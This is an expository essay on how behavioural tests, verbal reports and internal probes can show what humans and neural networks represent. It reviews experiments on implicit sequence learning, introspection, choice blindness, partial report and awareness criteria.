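# Can behavioural and report-based tests show what a system represents?

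## Information, content and format: what the tests are meant to find

In cognitive science, a mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as the position of a light or the fact that food lies in one arm of a maze. Psychologists cannot observe these states directly in ordinary behaviour, so they infer them from what people say, from choices and reaction times, and from how learning carries over to new cases. Neuroscientists also record brain activity. Computer scientists ask similar questions about artificial neural networks, whose internal states they can read and alter.

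An experiment on memory loss shows why such inferences are difficult. Curran (1997), in *Higher-Order Associative Learning in Amnesia*, tested ten patients whose brain damage left them with severe trouble remembering new events. Four boxes stood in a row on a screen, and whenever one filled, the patient pressed the matching key as fast as possible. Curran did not tell the patients that a fixed sequence of twelve positions recurred between stretches of random positions. With one such sequence, they responded in an average of 550 milliseconds on random trials and 528 on sequence trials. Afterwards, six of the ten described the movement as random. When the patients rated how sure they were that they had met particular sequences before, they rated the real one no higher, on average, than the decoys.

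The question of whether these patients knew the sequence combines four questions: whether information about the sequence is present in them, what format it is in, which processes can access it (those that prepare the next key press, those that produce speech, or both), and whether it affects what they do. The gain of 22 milliseconds is evidence about presence and effect, since it could hardly have arisen unless something in the patients varied with the sequence and influenced their responses. The ratings are evidence about access. Neither result shows what format the information is in.

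Curran's main interest was close to the format question. In the original version of the task, which Nissen and Bullemer published in 1987, some positions came up more often than others, so participants could get faster just by learning which positions were common. Curran removed that shortcut with a sequence in which each position occurred equally often and followed every other position equally often. Predicting the next position therefore required knowing the previous two. Curran then compared responses to the same pair of positions inside and outside the sequence. Healthy participants were clearly faster inside it, but the patients' advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Curran concluded that amnesia impairs the learning of these longer dependencies, even though the patients' average gain in speed had looked normal. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion,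 because the analysis that compared the two groups directly found no reliable difference. Later work is also mixed. *Dissociable neural systems of sequence learning* cites several studies in which amnesic patients learned sequences and one in which their learning of a probabilistic sequence was impaired.

### Content and format

A state carries information about something when the two reliably vary together. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of heart rate, which carries information about excitement. Carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation in the sense that most philosophers and cognitive scientists want.

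A representation's content is what it is about, and a state with content can be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states vary with the object's position as reliably as anyone else's, so they have lost no information. They can be wrong only if they have a content, such as "the cup is on the left". Information also doesn't determine which content a state has. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

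Format is the form in which a system holds a content. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define it by the computational transformations that a representation can undergo, which makes format a matter of what a system can do with what it has. Take two machines that multiply. One holds a table of 144 entries, from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, and looks up the answer. The other holds a procedure: add the first number to a running total as many times as the second number requires. Both give 56 for 7 × 8, and over the whole table they agree on every product. (One might object that the second machine holds no products until it computes them. What the two share, strictly, is the same pairing of questions with answers.)

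An experimenter could distinguish the two formats in several ways, though not by checking 7 × 8 again. The first machine has no entry for 13 × 14, while the second returns 182. Erasing one entry makes the first machine fail on one product, but breaking the adding step makes the second fail on almost all of them. The second machine also takes longer to compute 7 × 12 than 7 × 2, while the first machine may not.

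Real experiments seldom separate content from format cleanly. For example, a patient who has learned only which positions are frequent and one who has learned chains of three positions differ in both the amount and the form of what they have learned.

Format also affects access to information. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but Baker and colleagues describe its format as unusable until further processing has made object identity explicit. They compare the information to an encrypted file, whose contents exist, in a sense, only for those who hold the key. Access depends on connections too, since a state in one brain area is of no use to another area that it cannot influence.

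### Tests of behaviour

The obvious test is to ask the subject for a verbal report, which is her own statement of what she knows, perceives or did. A correct report shows that she can put the information into words, but not that the same knowledge guided her actions, since she may have guessed or worked out the answer only when asked. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* (Schwarb and Schumacher, 2012) reports that 11 of 12 participants in Nissen and Bullemer's first experiment said they had noticed a sequence. Their statements do not show how much of their speed came from noticing it.

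A denial is no easier to interpret, because the subject may lack the information, hold it in a form she cannot express, or have lost it by the time anyone asks. *Training-related changes in neural beta oscillations* points out that random trials mixed into the training can interfere with what a person has learned, so a test at the end may miss knowledge that was there earlier. This could have happened in Curran's study, which mixed random trials into every block. Curran offers a partial defence of the recognition ratings used as an awareness measure, meaning a test of whether a subject consciously has some information. Undergraduates who were told about the sequence in advance scored better on the same ratings, so the ratings can register such knowledge when it exists. This answers the worry that the ratings are insensitive, but not the worry that subjects had forgotten the sequence by the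 time they were tested.

Psychologists also distinguish direct from indirect tests. In a direct test the experimenter asks for the information, and in an indirect test the experimenter looks for its effect on a task whose instructions do not mention it. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, distinguish the two by their instructions. "Which of these words were on the list?" refers to a past event, so the test is direct. "Complete the letters t-a-b with the first word that comes to mind" refers only to the task at hand, so the test is indirect, and the measure is how much more often people write "table" if they have studied that word. Frensch and Miner (1994) apply the same distinction to the button-pressing experiments, where reaction time is the indirect measure and recall and prediction of the next position are direct measures.

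Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork avoid using these labels as names for kinds of memory, because a person completing the letters may recall the list without trying to. An indirect effect therefore shows that the information influenced the task, but not whether the person was aware of it. If no effect appears, the information may be absent, the task may not draw on it, or the effect may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in performance.

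Direct tests can also mislead. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) describes a participant who must say whether a quickly masked shape was a square or a diamond. She never sees the shape, but answers correctly because one of the two shapes makes a certain spot on the screen flicker. Failure can wrongly suggest that a participant did not see the feature that drives the indirect effect, when the experimenter has asked about a different one.

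A generalisation test uses new cases, chosen so that different formats predict different responses. The product 13 × 14 is such a case for the two machines. In the button-pressing task, researchers usually replace the trained sequence, without warning, with another that has the same frequencies and the same pairs. If responses slow down, the participant had learned more than a tally of these. In work reviewed by Schwarb and Schumacher, Cohen and colleagues trained people to respond with four fingers and then had them use one index finger for every response. They still benefited from the sequence, which counts against the idea that they had stored only a string of particular finger movements.

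Success on a new case rules out only the formats under which the system would have failed it. For example, a machine with a larger multiplication table would also answer 13 × 14 correctly. Failure may mean that the system's knowledge is narrow, or that the new case is hard for some unrelated reason.

### Competence and performance

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists describe that last possibility as a gap between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as though they did not know that things fall, though clumsy hands could explain this. When psychologists measured looking instead, infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one that rested on a surface.

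The distinction can be abused, because someone determined to defend a competence can blame every failure on the test. Researchers can guard against this by identifying the obstacle, removing it and testing again, which may strengthen or weaken the case for the competence. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim, who learned words and short phrases but never the syntax. In that case, removing the obstacle strengthened the argument that the competence was missing.

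Language models, programs that assign probabilities to strings of text, present less familiar obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to human-like knowledge. They cite experiments in which Hu and Frank tested grammar both by asking a model which of two sentences was better and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so a wrong answer to the question need not mean that the model is insensitive to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single test result can neither establish nor disprove a capacity.

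### Looking inside

If behaviour is an uneven guide, researchers can examine internal states directly. This is simplest to see in artificial networks, which consist of many arithmetic units arranged in successive layers. In the basic design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives suitable outputs. Researchers can record every activation for any input, which no one can do with a living human brain.

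Decoding means predicting a variable from such recordings. For example, to decode whether the subject of a sentence is plural, researchers collect a layer's activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for many sentences and fit a linear probe. This is a small classifier that computes the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ and outputs "plural" when the sum exceeds a threshold t. With three units, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) give 1.8, hence "plural", while (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) give −0.2, hence "singular". Fitting changes the probe's weights but not the network. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the same procedure for brain scans, with one number for each small block of tissue. Researchers then test the classifier on scans that were not used to train it.

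Accuracy above chance on new examples shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the system itself uses the information, because a classifier can exploit patterns that the brain ignores. Failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Suppose two units are each on (1) or off (0), and the variable is whether exactly one of them is on. The two activations together determine the answer, but no linear probe can compute it. A probe that answers "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t for the two "yes" cases, and t ≥ 0 for the case in which both units are off. Then w₁ + w₂ > t, so the probe wrongly answers "yes" when both are on. In brain scans, a probe can also fail because the relevant activity may be too local or too brief for the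 scanner to detect, as Baker and colleagues mention.

Researchers find out what a state does by changing it and observing the effect on behaviour. The crudest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero. Amnesia resembles an ablation, though no experimenter chose it. If removing a component makes a network get verbs wrong after plural subjects but changes little else, that is good evidence that the network used the component for grammatical number. If the output turns to gibberish, the result is almost no evidence about number. An ablation without effect may mean that the component does nothing, or that another part of the network carries the same information and takes over.

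Internal evidence can also explain behaviour that looks like ignorance. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on networks trained in modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such a network could, in effect, combine both of the multiplying machines, already containing a general algorithm for the task while answers memorised from the training examples interfered with it. Its scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers.

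### The views

Researchers disagree about how much each of these methods can show. Some hold that people can report what they know if the experimenter asks at the right time and about the right thing. Others hold that claims about awareness, or its absence, require direct and indirect tests of the same information. A long-standing view in the study of learning is that generalisation to well-chosen new cases reveals the format of knowledge. Critics reply that different formats, paired with suitable processes, can produce the same behaviour. Many philosophers favour the view that information counts as represented only if the system uses it.

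## The view that people can report what they know

The best-developed defence of verbal reports comes from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposed treating what people say as behaviour that a theory of the mind has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements. They expanded the argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, in 1984.

Their theory starts from a standard picture of memory. Short-term memory, which psychologists now usually call working memory, holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person has just attended to. Long-term memory holds far more, but she has to bring an item back into short-term memory before she can talk about it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head holds a carried 3, the partial product 315 and the answer 765 at different moments, and she can report each of them. Someone adding 3 and 4 just retrieves the answer,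 so only the result enters short-term memory. Long practice has a similar effect. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster than one interpreted line by line but no longer makes its intermediate steps available.

On this account, thinking aloud differs from explaining oneself. A person who thinks aloud only voices what she is already attending to, putting it into words if it is an image. To explain why she did something, she may need information she never attended to, which she then has to infer.

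If so, explaining should change the course of thought, but thinking aloud should not. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon review, people had to work out which feature marked the correct letter in a pair. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, though they took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith had people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one shifts disks between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards, so asking for reasons had changed how they thought.

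People who think aloud could misdescribe their thoughts even if speaking doesn't disturb them. The only study Ericsson and Simon found that claimed a mismatch between what people said during a task and what they did was by Verplanck and Oskamp, whose participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule, or one that overlapped with it, on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they said. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that with two piles, a person who guesses is right half the time. If people knew the answer on a proportion k of trials and guessed on the rest, they would be right on k + (1 − k)/2 of them, and setting this equal to 0.718 gives k = 0.436. That is slightly less than the proportion of trials on which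 they stated a suitable rule, so the results don't show that people knew more than they said. Dulany and O'Connell also ran the experiment again and checked each card against the rule just stated. People placed the card contrary to that rule on 11 of 34,408 trials.

This consistency is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have just stated a rule have a reason to follow it, so the statement may have guided their behaviour without showing what would have guided it if they had said nothing.

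Ericsson and Simon's conditions for a trustworthy report follow from the theory. The experimenter should ask during the task or immediately after it, about a particular occasion rather than how the person generally does such things, and only for information the person would have attended to anyway. The question should not suggest its own answer, because a person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without consulting her memory. It is better evidence if she mentions X unprompted while describing how she got to the solution, since it is hard to see where the detail came from unless she had used it. Pressing people for an answer is risky for the same reason that leading questions are. In one study, a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he was about to win on a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the others, he said he didn't know. When the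 experimenters insisted, he gave a wrong description.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to figures from a later paper by Nisbett and Wilson, quoted by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

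Those percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred such experiments, so the effect is probably real. Nakajima and colleagues found that Japanese shoppers also favoured the right, but an earlier study in American supermarkets found a preference for the middle. The cause may be the hand people use rather than position itself. In another of Nakajima's experiments, people who picked up goods with the right hand took 62% of them from the right-most row, and people using the left hand took 63% from the left-most.

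Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked about the causes of their own behaviour apply theories shared by those around them, rather than remembering what moved them. By such theories, the passers-by would count knit, sheerness and weave as reasons for liking stockings, but not a place on a table. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". This doubled their average chance of later giving a related word, such as Tide when asked for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

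If people rely on shared theories, an outsider should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to make four judgements about a job applicant from her file. Versions of the file differed in five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each factor had affected their judgements, while observers who had never seen the file said how such factors would affect theirs. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, both groups' answers were accurate, with a correlation with the factors' true effects of 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the observers. For how much they liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the observers did no better. Across all four judgements, the two groups agreed closely about the factors' effects (0.77 to 0.99), whether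 or not they were right.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is an early version of the test for privileged access, which requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not support. Researchers now apply that test to language models' reports about themselves. The standard is good, but this experiment was poorly suited to applying it. Each correlation was based on five factors, with answers averaged over many people, so if one reader knew that she in particular was put off by spilled coffee, the averaging would have hidden it. Ericsson and Simon also object that a reader who has seen only one version of a file has no memory of how she would have reacted to another.

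The stockings raise a similar problem. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the right-most pair, but 21 did. On the simplest reading, position changed the choices of about eight of them, and the other 13 were right to deny its influence. The interviewer could not tell the two groups apart, and perhaps the people themselves could not either. Explanations that cited the weave are harder to defend, since every pair had the same weave.

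Ericsson and Simon mainly reply that Nisbett and Wilson asked people for the causes of their behaviour, so the results don't bear on reports of the contents of thought. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and plans, and often the intermediate results of her thinking. Ericsson and Simon observe that short-term memory holds exactly these things. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, also argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper who says that she looked along the row and that the last pair felt smoothest may be describing her experience accurately, even though that pair was no smoother and felt smoothest to her because it came last.

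This reply succeeds against the broadest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, but an older experiment by Maier shows that they still have an important point. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart to hold at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon note that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint, while those who forgot it described a single leap, as one would expect if the hint had passed through short-term memory too briefly to leave a trace. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.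 Forgetting explains why they left out the real cause, but not why they named a false one. People apparently don't notice when they are inferring a cause rather than remembering it, and an experimenter who hears only their answer can't tell either.

### Swapped faces

The stocking experiment reveals the error only in group statistics. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect it in one person on a single trial. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with double cards to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

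Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Judges who did not know which choices had been swapped rated the explanations of swapped choices as no less confident, detailed or emotional than the others. Some explanations could only refer to the new face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised dark hair. A few could only refer to the original face, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said that she had liked the smile.

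Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it, though interviews are also verbal reports.

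The participants spoke within seconds of choosing, so forgetting over a long delay can't be the explanation. But they had the wrong photograph in front of them and were asked for reasons, so Ericsson and Simon could say that the new picture had displaced the old one from short-term memory and that the participants then inferred their reasons. The failure to notice the swap is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what people had just picked rather than why. A later experiment by members of the same group suggests that people check such outcomes partly against their own movements. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

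### Stated weights and fitted weights

All these experiments use conditions that encourage mistakes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how accurately people report on a more ordinary kind of decision. Participants chose between two rental homes 100 times, with each home described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

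To check these ratings, Morris and colleagues worked out the weights implied by the participants' choices. In the simplest model, a person gives each attribute a weight w and computes a home's value as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉, where each x is the home's score on that attribute. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A home scoring 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.415, and one scoring 0.3 and 0.9 is worth 0.405, so she narrowly prefers the first. A computer can search for the weights that best reproduce her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, because earlier studies had assumed that everyone computes the full sum. They found that only about 40% of their own participants did so.

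Across the nine attributes, the correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half the participants in the studies of homes decided on one attribute, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at saying which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got it entirely right, compared with 17% for guessing.

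Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. New participants each saw all of one earlier participant's choices and estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films than that of the people who had made the choices. The people who chose therefore had some information that wasn't in the options or the choices.

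That information may not have come from introspection at the time. A person may know from years of renting, for example, that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. The task also made accurate reporting easier, because participants saw every attribute in a table and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Few decisions outside a laboratory are made under these conditions. The result still surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the correlation for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

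Ericsson and Simon would largely expect this contrast with the stockings. Someone comparing two homes may well say to herself "this one's bigger, but the road is busy", which puts the attributes and some sense of their importance into short-term memory. Nobody comparing stockings says to herself that one pair is on the right. Whether people can report an influence seems to depend more on whether they attended to it as a cause than on whether it was one.

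### More letters than anyone can name

Reports can also be incomplete even when people make no mistakes. In a study published in 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to name all twelve managed between four and five, and many insisted that they had seen more. They said the rest had gone by the time they had named a few.

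Sperling solved this by asking people to name only one row of letters, which a high, medium or low tone identified just after the letters vanished. He compared this partial report to a school examination, which samples a student's knowledge with a few questions that she can't foresee. People named about three of the four letters in the chosen row. Since they did not know in advance which row that would be, they must have had about three quarters of every row available when the tone sounded, or about nine of the twelve letters. That is twice as many as they could name when asked for all of them.

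In general, if the array has N letters and people report a proportion p of the requested row, averaged over all the rows, the estimated number of letters available is p × N. Always concentrating on one row does not inflate the estimate, because someone who named all four letters in the top row and none elsewhere would have a p of one third and an estimate of only four letters. The estimate also depends on when the tone sounds. According to a Hanover College guide to the experiment, by about half a second after the letters disappear, the estimate has dropped to the range of what people can report without a cue.

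The full report was limited because people lost most of the letters in the second or two it took to name the others, not because they lacked the information to begin with. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, since they describe brief sensory stores whose contents mostly fade before reaching short-term memory.

Researchers disagree about whether people consciously *saw* the extra letters. The philosopher Ned Block accepts the participants' own account, that they consciously experienced nearly all the letters but couldn't report them all. The psychologist Sid Kouider and his colleagues reply that people saw a few letters and some fragments, and assumed that the rest were letters too. In a version of the experiment by de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider, some of the characters outside the requested row were rotated or mirrored, and participants often took them for ordinary letters. That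 favours Kouider's side, though Block can answer that a person may see a shape clearly without having time to notice that it is back to front. Another philosopher, Ian Phillips, adds that the tone comes so soon that it may change what the person experiences. The arithmetic can't settle the disagreement, because it counts only the letters that people could have reported and doesn't measure what they experienced.

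### When a report is missing

A correct and specific report is strong evidence that the person had the information reported. Someone who correctly names three letters from a row picked at random must have had information about them in a form they could put into words. The stocking experiment doesn't cast doubt on such reports. It does give good reason to doubt explanations of the form "I did it because…", especially when the true cause is something nobody would think to mention.

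A missing report supports much weaker conclusions, partly because what people report depends so much on the question. In many conditioning experiments, the experimenter rewarded participants for certain words, such as plural nouns, by saying "good", and they began to produce more of them. Early investigators asked at the end what people thought the experiment had been about, got vague answers and concluded that the learning was unconscious. Ericsson and Simon point out that some of these interviews followed a further run of trials without rewards, which could have led people to drop a correct idea. When DeNike had participants write down their thoughts during the experiment, their behaviour changed on the same trial on which they first wrote a correct hypothesis. Some participants in these experiments had instead worked out a rule that overlapped with the experimenter's. Someone who believes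 that the experimenter likes lists of jewels will say "rubies" and "emeralds" and be rewarded, but an experimenter looking for the answer "plural nouns" will record her as unaware.

Even a report given at the right time, in answer to the right question, can leave something out. In a concept-learning experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, participants wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted test items. A week later, they sorted the items again from their own written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The participants' second attempts agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempts. The participants had evidently known something in the first session that they did not write down, perhaps particular examples that the test items reminded them of. The psychologist Karl Duncker had warned decades earlier that a record of someone thinking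 aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

The same caution applies to Curran's amnesic patients. Those who called the movement on the screen random may have had no conscious knowledge of the sequence, or they may have noticed a fragment of it without thinking it amounted to a pattern. We can't tell which from their words alone, so a claim that they were unaware needs other tests, each with its own criteria.

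## The view that awareness must be measured by matched tests

Curran's patients responded faster to a repeating sequence that most of them described as random. Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed many experiments with similar results in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They agreed that people can often do things they can't describe, but argued that this gap is very weak evidence of unconscious learning, because most experimenters had compared a sensitive test of learning with a poor test of awareness.

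They proposed two requirements for a fair comparison. The Information Criterion is that the awareness test must ask about the information that improved performance. If an experimenter rewards plural nouns and a participant earns her rewards by listing jewels, asking her about plurals violates this criterion. The Sensitivity Criterion is that the awareness test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. A student who can't list the capitals of West Africa may still pick Accra out of four cities. This doesn't show that she knew it unconsciously, because listing is harder than choosing.

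It is hard to prove that a test detects everything a person consciously knows. Shanks and St. John therefore recommend making the awareness test and the performance test as alike as possible apart from their instructions. If the awareness test encourages people to use whatever they consciously remember, they should use at least as much conscious knowledge on it as on the performance test. If they still do better on the performance test, that would be good evidence of unconscious learning.

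### A rule that nobody could state

Shanks and St. John apply both criteria to a widely cited experiment that Lewicki and colleagues published in 1987. People watched a screen divided into four quadrants and pressed a button to show which one contained the digit 6. The trials came in groups of seven. On the first six the digit appeared alone, but on the seventh, "complex" trial it was hidden among 36 digits. Its quadrants on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its quadrant on the seventh. For example, if it appeared in C, A, D and B on those four trials, it always appeared in A on the seventh.

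People got faster at finding the digit across 4,608 complex trials. Near the end, the experimenters changed the rules so that the digit appeared diagonally opposite its expected place. People slowed down, so general practice can't explain the whole improvement. Yet nobody could state any of the rules, or even say which four of the six simple trials mattered.

To count as aware, a participant had to report a complete set of four positions along with the position that followed. Shanks and St. John point out that much less knowledge would have helped. For example, when the digit appeared in quadrant A on the sixth trial, the probability that it would appear on the seventh was 1/3 each for A and D and 1/6 each for B and C. Someone who knew only this could guess the right quadrant one time in three, instead of one in four. She would need to search 2.5 quadrants on average if she looked in random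 order, but only about 2.2 if she started with A and D. She could tell the experimenter that "after A it's usually A or D" and still be scored as unaware.

This argument shows only that knowing fragments of the rule could have produced some of the improvement. Shanks and St. John had no record of what Lewicki's participants had noticed. But the experimenters claimed that the knowledge was unconscious, so it was up to them to rule out this simpler explanation.

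The interview also did badly on the Sensitivity Criterion. During the task, the divided screen, the keys and the positions just shown could remind people of what came next, but the interview provided none of these cues. Nelson's experiments had shown that people can recognise items they failed to recall, while the reverse did not happen. Participants may also have kept quiet about fragments because they thought the experimenter wanted to hear only about rules.

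Asking earlier doesn't easily solve the problem. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues, people saw pairs of pictures and were later asked which had gone together. Their apparent awareness of the pairings was 18% when they were asked only afterwards and 77% when they had also answered questions during learning, presumably because the questions drew their attention to the pairings.

Shanks and St. John insist that their tests could detect unconscious learning. Lovibond showed people pictures of flowers and mushrooms, one of which came before an electric shock. Participants continually moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock, while electrodes recorded the changes in skin conductance that accompany fear. If people's skin had responded more to the picture that predicted the shock, while the pointer and a later interview showed no awareness of the difference, Lovibond would have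 had good evidence of unconscious learning. But only people who knew which picture predicted the shock responded to it more strongly. This supports Shanks and St. John, though the lack of a stronger response among the unaware participants is itself a null result, which is easy to get with a small group.

### What people think they know

Shanks and St. John count knowledge as conscious if a suitable test can elicit it. A person who keeps choosing the right answer therefore counts as aware even if she sincerely says that she is guessing. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, object that this standard misses part of what people ordinarily mean by "unconscious", because it ignores whether she is aware of having the knowledge.

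Proponents of this view borrow a distinction from Cheesman and Merikle's research on perception. Suppose an experimenter makes a flash on a screen gradually harder to see. The observer reaches the subjective threshold when she says she is only guessing whether there was a flash, although her guesses are still better than chance. She reaches the objective threshold when the flash is so hard to see that her guesses are no better than chance. Cheesman and Merikle found that stimuli below the subjective threshold could affect behaviour, but they did not find such effects below the objective threshold.

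Dienes and Berry describe two ways of applying the subjective threshold to learning. The guessing criterion is met if people score above chance on the answers they call guesses. If someone says she is guessing on 60 questions with two options each, luck alone would give her about 30 correct answers, so a score of 42 would suggest that she knows more than she thinks. The zero-correlation criterion is met if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, for example if a person is 65% confident on average both when she is right and when she is wrong.

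One reason to ask people what they think they know is that counting their correct answers cannot show whether they believe they have knowledge. Dienes and Berry also argue, more practically, that if knowledge below the subjective threshold behaves differently from knowledge above it, the threshold marks a real psychological division, whatever we decide to call conscious. They suggest, for example, that knowledge below the threshold transfers less readily to new tasks and is less disturbed by distraction, though they accept that the evidence was not yet convincing.

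People may, however, use "guess" to mean a hunch they wouldn't care to defend. The confidence scale also matters. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, describes an experiment on artificial grammars (rules for stringing letters together) in which Dienes and Altmann found no correlation between accuracy and confidence, which participants rated from 50 to 100. Tunney and Shanks got the same result with this scale, but when participants could choose between only two levels, they were systematically more confident in their correct answers. The zero correlation may therefore have arisen because people found the 50-to-100 scale hard to use. Confidence measures need to be sensitive for the same reason that recognition tests do.

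### Putting both tests on one scale

Much of the later argument is about a task called contextual cueing. People search for a letter T among several Ls and report which way the T is turned. Some displays recur throughout the experiment, and people become faster on these than on new ones. At the end, the experimenter mixes old and new displays and asks participants which they have seen before.

Counting how many old displays a person recognises isn't enough, because someone who answers "yes" every time will recognise them all. One participant in *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing* did exactly that, and the researchers left that person out. The usual solution is a measure of sensitivity called d-prime, written d′. It combines the hit rate H, the proportion of old displays that a person calls old, with the false-alarm rate F, the proportion of new displays that she calls old:

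d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal distribution: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. A person who says "yes" to 69% of the old displays and 31% of the new ones has a d′ of about 1. Someone who says "yes" to 80% of both has a d′ of 0.

In one experiment in *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing*, 28 people had a hit rate of 55.8% and a false-alarm rate of 52.9%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.61). When the researchers pooled 83 people from three experiments, the rates were 58.4% and 50.3%, and the difference was close to significance (p = 0.08). These averages give a d′ of 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. Conscious knowledge of a few displays would produce a similarly small effect. Each person judged 24 displays. If 12 were old, and everyone definitely recognised two of these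 and guessed on the rest, the expected hit rate would be (2 + 5)/12, or 58.3%, and the expected false-alarm rate would be 50%.

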